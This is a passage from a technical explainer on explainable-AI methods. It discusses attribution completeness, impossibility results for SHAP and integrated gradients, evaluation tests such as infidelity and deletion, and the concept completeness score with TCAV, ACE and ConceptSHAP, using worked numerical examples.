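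The condition on L excludes integrated gradients when there is more than one feature, because a model with a tiny output can have steep slopes in different features that cancel each other along the line. But the gradient can't change along the line by more than M times the distance, so integrated gradients obey a similar bound. In either case, a complete method fails at local questions to the extent that the model curves between the baseline and the input.

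Moving the baseline closer to the input reduces that bending. With a baseline of 0.75, f gets a credit of 0.25 and g gets −0.125, and the signs now match the slopes. The appropriate baseline depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the whole output or a small change.

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues distinguished local methods, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, from global methods, which describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline. In these terms, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that global methods can't be relied on to answer local questions. This result is useful because practitioners use SHAP values for recourse, but it isn't evidence that the global credits are wrong.

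Plain gradients also have this problem. According to Enouen and Liu, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that gradients can distinguish models whose output changes by more than εδ, when a feature changes by up to δ, from models whose output changes by at most εδ/2, but only if the slope changes little within that interval. For example, the functions x² and 0 both have a slope of 0 at x = 0, but moving x from 0 to 1 changes the output of x² by 1.

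### A reply from additive models

Enouen and Liu respond to the theorem by arguing that a SHAP value is the height of a curve at one point, and that tests which treat it as a slope are ill-posed. Recomputing a feature's SHAP value for every setting of that feature, with the others held fixed, gives the whole curve, which they call a trace. In the loan example with a baseline of 0, the credit at x = 1 is 1 for both models, but from x = 0.9 to x = 1.1 it rises from 0.9 to 1.1 for f and falls from 1.08 to 0.88 for g.

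They say that a trace easily answers all the tests of Bilodeau and colleagues, since each test moves a single feature. They also acknowledge that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the credits at a single input. In practice, though, querying the model directly takes less computation than a trace, because each point on the trace requires a full Shapley computation, while a single evaluation of the model at the same point gives the output itself.

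For Enouen and Liu, the real limitation of SHAP is interaction between features. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and compare two models:

- F = x₁x₂
- G = (x₁ + x₂)/2

At (1, 1), both models output 1, have an average output of 0, and give each feature a Shapley value of ½. Tracing a feature's credit as that feature alone moves doesn't distinguish the models either, because both give x₁/2 for x₁ and x₂/2 for x₂. Yet if both features flip to −1, F still outputs 1 while G outputs −1. The Shapley value divides the joint effect in F equally between the two features, which gives the same attributions as the two separate effects in G.

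Their main theorem generalises this. SHAP, read through such traces, can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if the models have no interactions. They derive a practical check from this theorem, in which the analyst trains a generalised additive model, a sum of flexible one-feature functions, on the same data. SHAP values are generally trustworthy for that dataset if the additive model matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, and otherwise the analyst should be wary. Enouen and Liu found a large gap between the two models on a task of classifying photographs of birds.

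The check is sensible but not conclusive. Two models can be equally accurate and compute different things, so it is better to check whether the predictions match. The check also misses one failure of conditional removal, the removal method Enouen and Liu use. When x₂ always equals x₁, the model 2x₁ is additive and would pass, but conditional removal still gives half the credit to x₂, which the model doesn't use. Enouen and Liu's analysis covers this case. They count redundancy between correlated features as an interaction and prove that the class of additive models is then strictly larger than the class on which SHAP succeeds.

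*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents its impossibility result as bleaker than that of Bilodeau and colleagues. Its theorems concern very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas it describes the other theorem as assuming complex functions with many linear pieces. The loan example needs only two pieces, so complexity isn't essential to the other theorem. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for credits assigned to groups of features instead of single features.

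### Slopes, totals and missing constants

An earlier impossibility result, in Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), shows that completeness can conflict with a requirement they call weak dependence. The result concerns piecewise-linear models, which include all ReLU networks. Within each region where such a model is linear, F(x) = w·x + b for fixed weights w and a constant b. Weak dependence requires an attribution to depend only on w and b within a region, so that it is the same for every input in that region. Gradients satisfy this requirement.

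Their notion of completeness is broader than the sum rule, since it only requires that one can recover the output, or the output difference, from the credits and the input. Even so, no attribution method has both properties for all piecewise-linear models.

A linear model of D features has D + 1 parameters, the D weights and the constant. Knowing its output everywhere in a region determines all of them. An attribution that is fixed within the region has only D numbers, which aren't enough to compute the output throughout the region unless some artificial encoding packs two numbers into one.

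Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a model that computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give these credits:

| Input | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the function's slope in x₁ is three times its slope in x₂, yet the credits rank the features in three different ways. Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two rows counter-intuitive.

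Whether they are depends on the question. The model above jumps to 0 away from the diagonal, which makes it hard to reason about, but the continuous model

x₁ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

gets exactly the same credits at all three inputs. It is additive, so each feature's contribution is unambiguous. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1.5 adds 3.5 to the output and raising x₁ by the same amount adds 2.5. The credits are right about how the output got from 0 to 6 and uninformative about what a further small increase would do.

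Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving credit to the biases too. For a ReLU network, the output exactly equals the gradient times the input, summed over features, plus the gradient times the bias, summed over biases. These full gradients satisfy both properties, but they can move credit from the input to the network's own parameters. For example, in the saturating network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the whole output of 1 is credited to the outer constant, and x gets nothing. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret turn the full gradients into a picture called FullGrad. They first take absolute values and rescale each layer's map, so the picture is no longer complete.

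### Rankings that depend on the training run

Correlated features raise another difficulty. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use "complete" in yet another sense, to describe a ranking that orders every feature without ties. They argue that when some features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another), no ranking can be at once complete in this sense, faithful to the model, and stable across retraining with different random seeds.

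When two features carry nearly the same information, some equally good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A faithful ranking has to put first whichever feature the model relies on more, so its order changes between models. A stable ranking keeps the same order across models, so a ranking without ties can't be both faithful and stable. This proof doesn't depend on whether the credits add up, so the result holds even if the credits for every trained model have a gap of zero.

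Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, they derive that the feature chosen first is overweighted by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This factor is about 5 when ρ is 0.9. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features, which they say brings the rate of flipped rankings below 1%.

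The document is a preprint dated 22 May 2026 by three self-described independent researchers, and it names no journal or conference. The proof assistant Lean checked the theorems, which is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but can't show that the assumptions fit real models. One assumption, for example, is that a feature's credit is proportional to how often the model's trees split on it. The core argument doesn't use that assumption, but the factor for gradient boosting depends on assumptions of this kind. The preprint also misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Shapley values have both.

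Instability across training runs also occurs in neural networks. *Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps from electrocardiogram classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds. The average correlation between maps was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14, although all the networks performed well. Even for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm, the average was only 0.57. The study relates this to implementation invariance, but that axiom covers only networks with identical outputs for every input, and networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions. Each network's attributions could therefore be correct despite the low correlation, but one network's map should not be treated as a finding about hearts.

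### Checking groups of features

If the total says so little, an analyst can check smaller sums as well. Ancona and colleagues introduced a property called sensitivity-n for this. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group S of n features,

[sum of aᵢ over i in S] = F(x) − F(x with the features in S set to the baseline).

When n equals the total number of features, the only group contains every feature, and the condition is completeness. When n is 1, each feature's credit must equal the drop in output from removing that feature alone, which is how occlusion assigns credit.

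The model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, shows why no method passes at every n. Passing at n = 1 requires credits of (1, 1), which occlusion gives, but passing at n = 2 requires credits that sum to 1. Integrated gradients give (½, ½), so they pass only at n = 2. If an attribution passed at every n, the effect of removing any group of features would equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the model would behave additively under removals.

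Interactions of this kind are common in images. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which remains recognisable when any single pixel is missing but not when all the pixels of a wheel are. Credits that correctly give the effect of removing each pixel alone will be nearly zero, so they will misstate the effect of removing the wheel. Ancona and colleagues observed the same thing when they covered parts of an image with grey squares, and the resulting map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large.

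Because perfect scores are unattainable, Ancona and colleagues treat sensitivity-n as a matter of degree. They draw random groups of n features and measure the correlation between the sum of each group's attributions and the change in output when the group is removed. Sampling also limits the computation, since 20 features already have 184,756 groups of size 10. The arbitrary rule that credits one corner pixel passes the sum check but does badly at small n, because most groups omit the corner and receive a sum of zero regardless of their effect.

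Because this test measures correlation, it can't detect errors of scale, and doubling every credit leaves the score unchanged. An analyst also has to choose n, and different values may favour different methods. Removing many features at once also means running the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on, which is the same problem that independent removal has.

### Infidelity

A related measure lets the analyst decide which changes to the input matter. In 2019 Yeh proposed it with a different group of co-authors from those of the completeness score, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. The analyst chooses a distribution of perturbations I, each a list of amounts to subtract from the features. Infidelity is the average over these perturbations of

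[(I₁a₁ + … + Iₙaₙ) − (F(x) − F(x − I))]².

Here aᵢ is the credit per unit of change, so a complete attribution must first be divided by the distance from the baseline. The bracket compares the output change predicted from the credits with the actual change. Lower values are better.

If every perturbation moves the input all the way to the baseline, infidelity is zero exactly when the attribution is complete. With other perturbations it can disagree sharply with completeness. For the model g at x = 1, compare the complete credit of 1 per unit with the gradient of −1:

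| Credit per unit | Infidelity when x drops by 0.1 | Infidelity when x drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 0.0324 | 0 |
| −1 (gradient) | 0.0004 | 4 |

Each credit has the lower infidelity for the kind of perturbation it describes. Making both perturbations equally likely still favors the complete credit. The best possible credit is then about 0.98, very close to the complete one, because large moves cause large errors and squaring magnifies them. Infidelity is therefore a good test for an analyst who can say which changes to the input are relevant, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two analysts about which changes those are. Its values also depend on the scale of the output, which makes them hard to compare across models.

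### Deletion tests

Deletion tests, like the one that compared baselines on Inception V4, depend only on the order of the credits. The analyst removes features in order of credit, largest first, and a good ranking makes the output fall early. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), removing the features in the right order (x₁, x₂, x₃) gives outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0, which average 2.5. The reverse order gives 6, 5, 3 and 0, which average 3.5.

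The credits (100, 10, 1) would get the best possible score in this test even though they add up to 111 instead of 6. A deletion test and a sum check therefore measure different aspects of an attribution, and neither can replace the other. The deletion test can also give every set of credits the same score. This happens for x₁x₂ at (1, 1), because removing either feature takes the output to 0.

Remove-and-retrain avoids running the model on unnatural images. The analyst trains a new network on images without the top-ranked pixels and measures how much accuracy it loses. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the new network may learn to use parts of the image that the old one ignored, so the test no longer explains the original model. In the extreme case of the coin flips, where x₂ always equals x₁, deleting x₁ and retraining gives a model that uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, although the original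 model, 2x₁, depended entirely on x₁. Srinivas and Fleuret report that FullGrad beat its competitors on both kinds of test, but conclude that no completely rigorous way of evaluating such maps exists yet.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises an objection that better ways of removing features wouldn't solve. Some features, called suppressors, have no statistical association with the target, but the model uses them to cancel noise in other features. Suppose the target is 1, one sensor reads the target plus noise of 0.5, and a second sensor reads only the noise. The model subtracts the second reading from the first and gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. With a baseline of zero, the credits are 1.5 and −0.5. They sum to the model's output, but the second credit goes to a sensor that by itself reveals nothing about the target.

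According to the article, integrated gradients, SHAP with either kind of removal, and relevance propagation all credit suppressors, and so do pixel-removal tests of faithfulness. Removing the second sensor changes the output from 1 to 1.5, so a deletion test rewards a method for crediting that sensor. This is correct if the question is what the model computes, but it misleads someone who reads the credits as a list of what is associated with the outcome, such as a doctor looking for signs of disease.

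### Randomised weights

Randomising a network's weights tests an attribution by changing the model instead of the input. If the attribution map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Another version of the test retrains the network on shuffled labels. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite research in which some attribution methods for images depended on neither the model nor the data. They also say that gradient × input tends to behave like an edge detector, and suggest that every method close to it may have the same problem. By their bound, this includes methods that are both complete and linear when the model is nearly linear.

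Srinivas and Fleuret go further than the randomisation test and ask that an attribution respond to any parameter change that changes the model's function. They fault gradients for ignoring the constant b₁ in a network such as w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. Their requirement seems too strict for methods that use a baseline. Changing b₁ shifts the output at the input and at the baseline by the same amount, so the difference between the two outputs stays the same and the credits have no reason to change.

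Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence for a method. A rule could use the weights only to pick a pixel at random, then assign that pixel the whole output difference. Its map would change completely whenever the weights did, and its credits would always sum to the output difference.

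## Computing the completeness score of a set of concepts

Concept methods describe a whole class or model, whereas an attribution covers one input. Two earlier concept methods, TCAV and ACE, measure whether a concept matters to a class, but not whether a set of concepts is enough to explain the model's predictions. Yeh and colleagues designed the completeness score to measure this.

### Concepts that matter

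Kim and colleagues call their relevance test TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. They split the network at a layer and write h for the function from that layer's activations to the logit of one class. For an input x and a concept vector v of length 1, they compute

S(x) = (gradient of h at the activations of x) · v,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step along v raises the logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which S is positive.

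Even a random set of photographs yields a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random photographs. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The analyst still has to think of the concepts and collect examples of them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that automates this step. ACE takes about 50 photographs of a class and segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes the segments to fit the network's input, runs them through the network and groups those with similar activations. After removing outliers, ACE treats each group as a concept and ranks the groups by TCAV score.

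Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception-V3. People picked the odd one out of six segments correctly 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with human-labelled concepts. Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training photographs the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

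A high TCAV score says little about how much a concept matters, because the score uses only the sign of S. Suppose ten concepts and an eleventh are each present (1) or absent (0), and a model computes the logit

0.1 × (sum of the ten concepts) + 5 × (the eleventh),

predicting the class when the logit exceeds 2.5. Raising any of the ten always raises the logit, so each has a perfect TCAV score of 1. But together they add at most 1 to the logit, so the eleventh concept alone decides every prediction. If it is an independent coin flip, someone who knows only the ten can do no better than guess.

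Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether their top concepts suffice for classification. On 1,000 validation images, they added segments back in order of their concept's importance, and the top five concepts were enough to get "within 80% of the original accuracy". Removing the top five caused errors on more than 80% of the images the network had classified correctly. They also pasted examples of a class's top four concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, whereas chance among 1,000 classes is 0.1% (the paper misprints it as 0.001%).

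These tests show that certain pieces of an image are enough for the network to make its prediction, but they do not establish that the concepts alone are enough. Pasting in a segment restores all of its pixels, and the network may use something in them other than the property a person sees.

### From activations to a score

To compute the completeness score, Yeh and colleagues split the network at a layer, as TCAV does, and pass only the concept activations on to the later layers. The layer's original activations consist of d numbers for each of T parts of the input. In the fifth convolutional block of VGG-16, T is 49, d is 512, and each part is a square of 164 by 164 pixels. In a text model, a part can be ten consecutive words. If every activation depends on the whole input, T is 1.

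The m concepts are vectors of d numbers, scaled to length 1. Yeh and colleagues also scale each part's activations to length 1, so the inner product of a part and a concept lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely their directions agree. They argue that a low value means only that the part is not close to the concept, so they set every inner product below a threshold β to 0. They then scale each part's vector of m resulting values to length 1.

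For example, suppose a part has inner products of 0.64, 0.48 and 0.1 with three concepts, and β is 0.2. The threshold sets the 0.1 to 0, which leaves (0.64, 0.48, 0). This vector has length 0.8, so scaling it to unit length gives final concept activations of (0.8, 0.6, 0). A part with inner products of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.1 has the same final activations. The scaling therefore keeps the relative strengths of the concepts in a part but discards how strongly the part shows them overall.

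With ten concepts, the 49 parts of a photograph yield 490 concept activations. The decoder maps these to the 25,088 numbers that the last layers of VGG-16 take as input. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units as the decoder, and train it so that the unchanged last layers give the right labels when run on its output. Keeping those layers makes the accuracy depend on the parameters of the model they want to explain, which it would not if they trained a new network to go straight from concept activations to labels. Training only the decoder also takes less computation.

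The completeness score is then

(accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model accuracy − chance).

Both accuracies come from validation data, and chance is the accuracy of random prediction. Take a classifier with 50 classes, so that chance is 0.02. If its accuracy is 0.90 and its accuracy from the concepts is 0.80, the score is

(0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.78 / 0.88 = 0.886.

With so many classes, correcting for chance barely changes the score, which would be 0.80/0.90 = 0.889 without the correction. With two equally common classes, chance is 0.5 and the same accuracies give 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

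The formula uses the best accuracy any decoder could reach. A trained decoder may fall short of that, so a low score can mean either that the concepts lack information or that the decoder was poorly trained. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues advise labeling more concepts if the score is low and the decoder is sound.

Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class, which uses only that class's examples in the numerator and keeps the overall denominator. The average of these scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall score. The class scores can reveal a class that the concepts miss. In the example above, a class that is never predicted correctly from the concepts scores −0.02/0.88, or about −0.02, and a class that is predicted correctly 99% of the time scores 1.10.

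### All but one concept

In the exclusive-or example, a model outputs 1 when an odd number of m switches are on. If one switch is missing from the concepts, even the best guess is right only half the time, which is also the chance level, so the score is

(0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

With all m switches, the accuracy is 1 and so is the score.

TCAV can miss every concept in a complete set. Suppose a model computes its output from two switches, x₁ and x₂, as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where 1 is on and 0 is off. The slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. The inputs with output 1 are (1, 0), where this slope is +1, and (0, 1), where it is −1. The slope is therefore positive for half of these inputs, which gives x₁ a TCAV score of 0.5, and by symmetry x₂ gets the same score. Kim and colleagues treat 0.5 as no effect. Yeh and colleagues explain that TCAV assumes a first-order relationship between concepts and outputs.

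A public reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called the example pathological, because a subset of concepts usually carries partial information. The reviewer added that a good score should show this, and that this score does. For instance, if a model outputs the majority vote of three switches, any one switch matches the output 75% of the time, for a score of 0.5. Adding a second switch leaves the accuracy at 75%, because half the time the two disagree and the third decides. Adding the third brings the score to 1. A concept's effect on the score therefore depends on which others are already in the set, which is why Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the score among concepts.

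### Learning concepts that raise the score

An analyst can compute the score for any set of concept vectors. Yeh and colleagues also use it to find concepts. Accuracy counts correct answers, so it does not change smoothly with the concept vectors and is unsuitable for gradient-based training. They instead adjust the concept vectors and the decoder together to maximise the log-probability that the last layers assign to the true label, keeping the rest of the network fixed.

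This objective alone would not produce readable concepts. For example, one vector might stand for stripes and another for hooves. If the analyst replaces them with their sum and their difference, and we ignore the threshold and the scaling, the decoder can recover the old activations by adding and subtracting the new ones. The score stays the same, but neither new vector stands for anything a person would name.

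Yeh and colleagues therefore add a regulariser, a term that rewards readable concepts:

R = λ₁ × [average inner product of each concept with its K nearest parts] − λ₂ × [average inner product between different concepts].

The nearest parts are the pieces of training inputs whose activations have the highest inner products with the concept. The λ₁ term pulls each concept vector towards a cluster of similar parts, so that a person can see what they share. The λ₂ term pushes the concepts apart. Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average class size.

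A reviewer asked how this works, since the best decoder changes whenever the concepts do. In the published version, Yeh and colleagues explain that they optimise both together, and that the decoder is a local optimum for the concepts once training converges. On one graphics card, finding the concepts and dividing the score among them took about 3 hours for their largest experiment and less than 20 minutes for the others.

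In a preliminary version, Yeh and colleagues proposed two definitions of completeness and showed that, under certain assumptions, both lead to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The later paper keeps a similar result for a squared-error stand-in for the score, which holds if the last layers preserve distances, the model fits the labels perfectly, the decoder is linear and T is 1. They call these assumptions extremely stringent. In a real network, a small error in the activations can change the prediction after passing through the last layers, so the directions that best rebuild the activations are not necessarily the ones that best preserve the predictions.

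### Three experiments

The first test used artificial images in which the right concepts were known. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions, but only five kinds affected the image's 15 yes-or-no labels. Several labels were exclusive-or combinations of two shapes. Yeh and colleagues used each method to find five concepts and tested whether people could recognise the five relevant shapes.

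In the user study, 20 graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at the ten nearest image parts for each concept and picked the shape those parts most clearly shared. Each student judged two of the five methods, so eight students judged each method. The alignment score in the table measures how accurately the concept vectors detect the five shapes, without using human judges.

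| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Agreement with the most common answer (of 5) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE on square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE on image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

All eight students identified all five shapes from the concepts that Yeh and colleagues had learned. Students agreed almost as often about the other methods' concepts, so those concepts were mostly clear. However, some repeated a shape already found or showed a shape that did not affect the labels, and optimising for completeness discourages both. Others, such as one of the PCA concepts, mixed two shapes.

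This is good evidence that the method works when the model depends on a few localised shapes. It is less certain whether the method finds readable concepts in ordinary photographs. One reviewer asked the researchers to run the user study on photographs instead, and wondered why they had not used ImageNet, as earlier work had.

For photographs, Yeh and colleagues used the Animals with Attributes dataset, which covers 50 kinds of animal, and an Inception-V3 network with an accuracy of 0.9. They trained on 26,905 images and evaluated on 2,965. They learned 70 concepts and deleted one of each pair whose inner product exceeded 0.95, which left 53. The term that pushes concepts apart had therefore not prevented near-duplicates. Their concepts had higher completeness scores than those from any other method they tried. The score was much lower when they left out the completeness objective but kept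 the regulariser.

Many of the 53 concepts serve several classes. One shows an oval head with large, round, dark eyes, which rabbits, squirrels and weasels share. Another shows grass, which matters for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Grass helps the classifier even though it is not part of the animal, much like the basketball jerseys. The paper shows examples only from concepts whose nearest image parts lie especially close to the concept vector, so the remaining concepts may be harder to interpret.

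The third experiment used film reviews from the IMDB website, 37,500 for training and 12,500 for testing, and a network that labels them positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts reached a completeness score of 0.97. Since chance is 0.5, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.888 from the concepts alone. The most frequent words near the four concept vectors suggest what they capture:

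- Concept 1 is direct condemnation, with words such as "worst" and "awful".
- Concept 2 is milder negativity, with "not", "too" and "even".
- Concept 3 mostly discusses the film, with "movies", "like" and "love".
- Concept 4 is praise, with "excellent" and "perfect".

To check that the concepts influence the network, Yeh and colleagues appended five phrases near one concept to every test review. The average prediction, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 without the phrases, 0.103 with those for concept 1, 0.364 for concept 2, 0.594 for concept 3 and 0.678 for concept 4. Predictions fell for the two negative concepts and rose for the others, which fits the concepts' descriptions. A reviewer suggested appending random words as a control, since unnatural text might shift the output by itself. That could explain some of the smaller shifts, but hardly why their directions matched the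 descriptions.

### What changes the number

A completeness score depends on choices the analyst makes before computing it. A second reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues listed the layer, the threshold, the number of concepts, the decoder and the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and complained that the submission discussed only the weights. Yeh and colleagues pick the layer by starting at the one closest to the output and moving back until they reach a layer the user "is happy with", a criterion the reviewer called "extremely subjective".

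Layers near the output contain more abstract concepts, each covering a larger part of the input. Moving the cut towards the output also makes a high score easier to get, because the layers before the cut have already done more of the classification. In the extreme case, an analyst could cut the network at the logits and call each class's logit a concept. These concepts would score close to 1 without explaining how the network classifies its inputs.

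The threshold was 0.2 for the artificial images, 0.3 for the reviews and 0 for the animals. On the artificial images, the score stayed above 0.93 for every threshold between 0 and 0.3, so the choice of threshold mattered little within that range. Even a threshold of 0 removes information, since it erases negative inner products. The 2022 chapter defines the score without a threshold or scaling. The thresholded and scaled numbers can be computed from the plain inner products, so the best decoder does at least as well under the 2022 definition for the same activations and concepts. Scores from the two definitions aren't directly comparable.

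Adding a concept can't lower the best possible score, because a decoder can ignore it. With plain inner products, any 512 linearly independent concept vectors would let a decoder rebuild VGG-16's activations exactly, whatever the vectors stood for. A score of 0.97 from four concepts is much stronger evidence than the same score from 400, so a reader needs to know the number of concepts to interpret the score. A larger decoder can also raise the score, sometimes higher than the concepts justify.

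Yeh and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.1 for the artificial images and reviews, and to 10 for the animals, where the deeper network was harder to optimise. The animal score stayed above 0.9 for weights between 2 and 20. They advise choosing the largest weights that still give a high score, usually above 0.95. An analyst who follows this advice has tuned the explanation to reach a certain score, so reaching it is no longer informative.

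Yeh and colleagues say that subtracting chance accuracy makes 0 the lowest score, but this is true only if chance is the accuracy of the best constant guess. Suppose 90% of examples belong to one of two classes and the model's accuracy is 0.95. Always guessing the common class gives an accuracy of 0.90. If the analyst sets chance to 0.5, an empty set of concepts scores (0.90 − 0.5)/(0.95 − 0.5) = 0.89 instead of 0.

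The last choice is what to count as a right answer. In the example with 50 classes, the model is right on 90 of every 100 photographs and the concepts on 80. The two may agree on as few as 70 photographs, if they make their mistakes on different ones, or on as many as 90, if the concepts also reproduce every mistake of the model. Measured against the model's own answers, the model's accuracy becomes 1, and the score lies anywhere between

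(0.70 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.69 and (0.90 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.90.

The score against true labels is 0.886 in every case. A decoder trained on true labels can correct some of the model's errors and push the score above 1. This is useful for testing whether the concepts suffice for the task, but it is a drawback when explaining this particular model.

### Other measures with the same name

Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *GCExplainer*, extended ACE to graph neural networks, which make predictions about networks of connected nodes, such as molecules. They cluster the nodes' activations in the last layer that combines information from neighbouring nodes, and treat each cluster as a concept. Their "completeness score" is the accuracy of a decision tree trained to predict the true label from the cluster. They credit this score to Yeh and colleagues, who define theirs differently.

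They do not correct their score for chance, divide it by the model's accuracy or run anything through the rest of the network to compute it. The table compares their scores on four of their seven datasets with the values that Yeh and colleagues' formula would give for the same accuracies, using equal odds for each class as the chance level.

| Dataset | Classes | Reported score | Model accuracy | Rescaled |
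|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 4 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 1.01 |
| BA-Community | 8 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 0.64 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 0.58 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 1.17 |

The Mutagenicity task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. Magister and colleagues interpret the score of 0.713 to mean that the concepts describe 71.3% of the dataset, although random guessing would score about 0.5. On four of the seven datasets, the tree is more accurate than the network it is supposed to explain. This is possible because the tree learns from the labels. The tree's accuracy shows that the clusters are informative about the task, but not that the network's last layers use the same information. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 0.753, but the seven scores in the paper average 0.891.

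The measure is still useful for choosing how many clusters to form. On BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with small house-shaped groups of nodes attached, the score was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15. Pictures of the clusters also showed that ten clusters separated finer kinds of node than five did.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* shows that one simple case needs no trained decoder. The concept c and the model's prediction h each take only the values 1 and −1, and the right answer is whatever the model predicts. Only two concept values exist, so the best decoder has only two decisions to make. For each value, it should produce the prediction that the model makes more often. If the model predicts 1 for a fraction p of the examples with a given concept value, that rule is right for the larger of p and 1 − p, which equals ½ + ½|2p − 1|. The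 average of h over those examples is 2p − 1, so the accuracy from the concept is

½ + ½ × [|average of h when c = 1| × P(c = 1) + |average of h when c = −1| × P(c = −1)].

Suppose 10% of photographs show stripes, and the model predicts "zebra" for 90% of the striped photographs and 1% of the others. The averages of h, which the analyst can find by counting, are 0.8 and −0.98, so the accuracy is ½ + ½ × (0.08 + 0.882) = 0.981.

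However, the formula gives only the accuracy term of the score, which is misleading here. The model answers "not zebra" for 90.1% of all photographs, so always guessing "not zebra" gives an accuracy of 0.901. Corrected for chance, the score is (0.981 − 0.901)/(1 − 0.901) = 0.81. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* states that the denominator of the full score equals 1 in this setting, but the denominator is the model's accuracy, which is 1, minus chance accuracy.

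The same paper interprets completeness as a measure of sufficiency (how often the model predicts the class when the concept is present) and TCAV as a measure of necessity (how strongly the concept is present when the model predicts the class). The link to TCAV depends on a theorem about a version of the test that averages S instead of counting its signs, applied at the last layer. The theorem guarantees that the two quantities agree within 0.1 only if the model predicts the class solely when the activations and the class's weight vector have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.999. Few classifiers are that strict, so the theorem supports the interpretation only in a narrow case.

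The counting argument extends to several binary concepts, with one majority vote for each combination of values. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, which a large dataset can cover, but 53 have about 9 × 10¹⁵, so the score needs a decoder that generalises between combinations. Counting also uses only the concept labels of the inputs, not the model's activations, so if the striped animals in the data are exactly the hoofed ones, "stripes" gets the same score as "hooves" for a hoof detector that does not use stripes.

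## Dividing a score or a prediction among concepts

The importance of each concept in a complete set depends on whether an analyst divides the completeness score or the model's output among the concepts. The completeness score is one number for a whole dataset, whereas an output, such as the "zebra" logit of one photograph, belongs to one input. A concept's share can be positive in one division and negative in the other. For example, phrases that condemn a film lower the predicted rating of the review that contains them, so their share of that output is negative. But they help to recover the right labels, so their share of the completeness score is positive.

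### Shares of the completeness score

Yeh and colleagues divide the score with ConceptSHAP, which is the Shapley value of a game whose players are concepts. The payoff of a group S is its completeness score η(S). With m concepts, the share of concept i is

sᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × (η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)).

Suppose concept A alone scores 0.6, concept B alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 0.9. If A joins first, it adds 0.6 and B then adds 0.3. If B joins first, it adds 0.5 and A then adds 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives A a share of 0.5 and B a share of 0.4.

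Shapley's four axioms also apply when the players are concepts, and ConceptSHAP is the only rule that satisfies all four. Efficiency means that the shares sum to the completeness score of the full set of concepts, which is 0.9 here. The other three axioms are symmetry, dummy and additivity (linearity applied to completeness scores).

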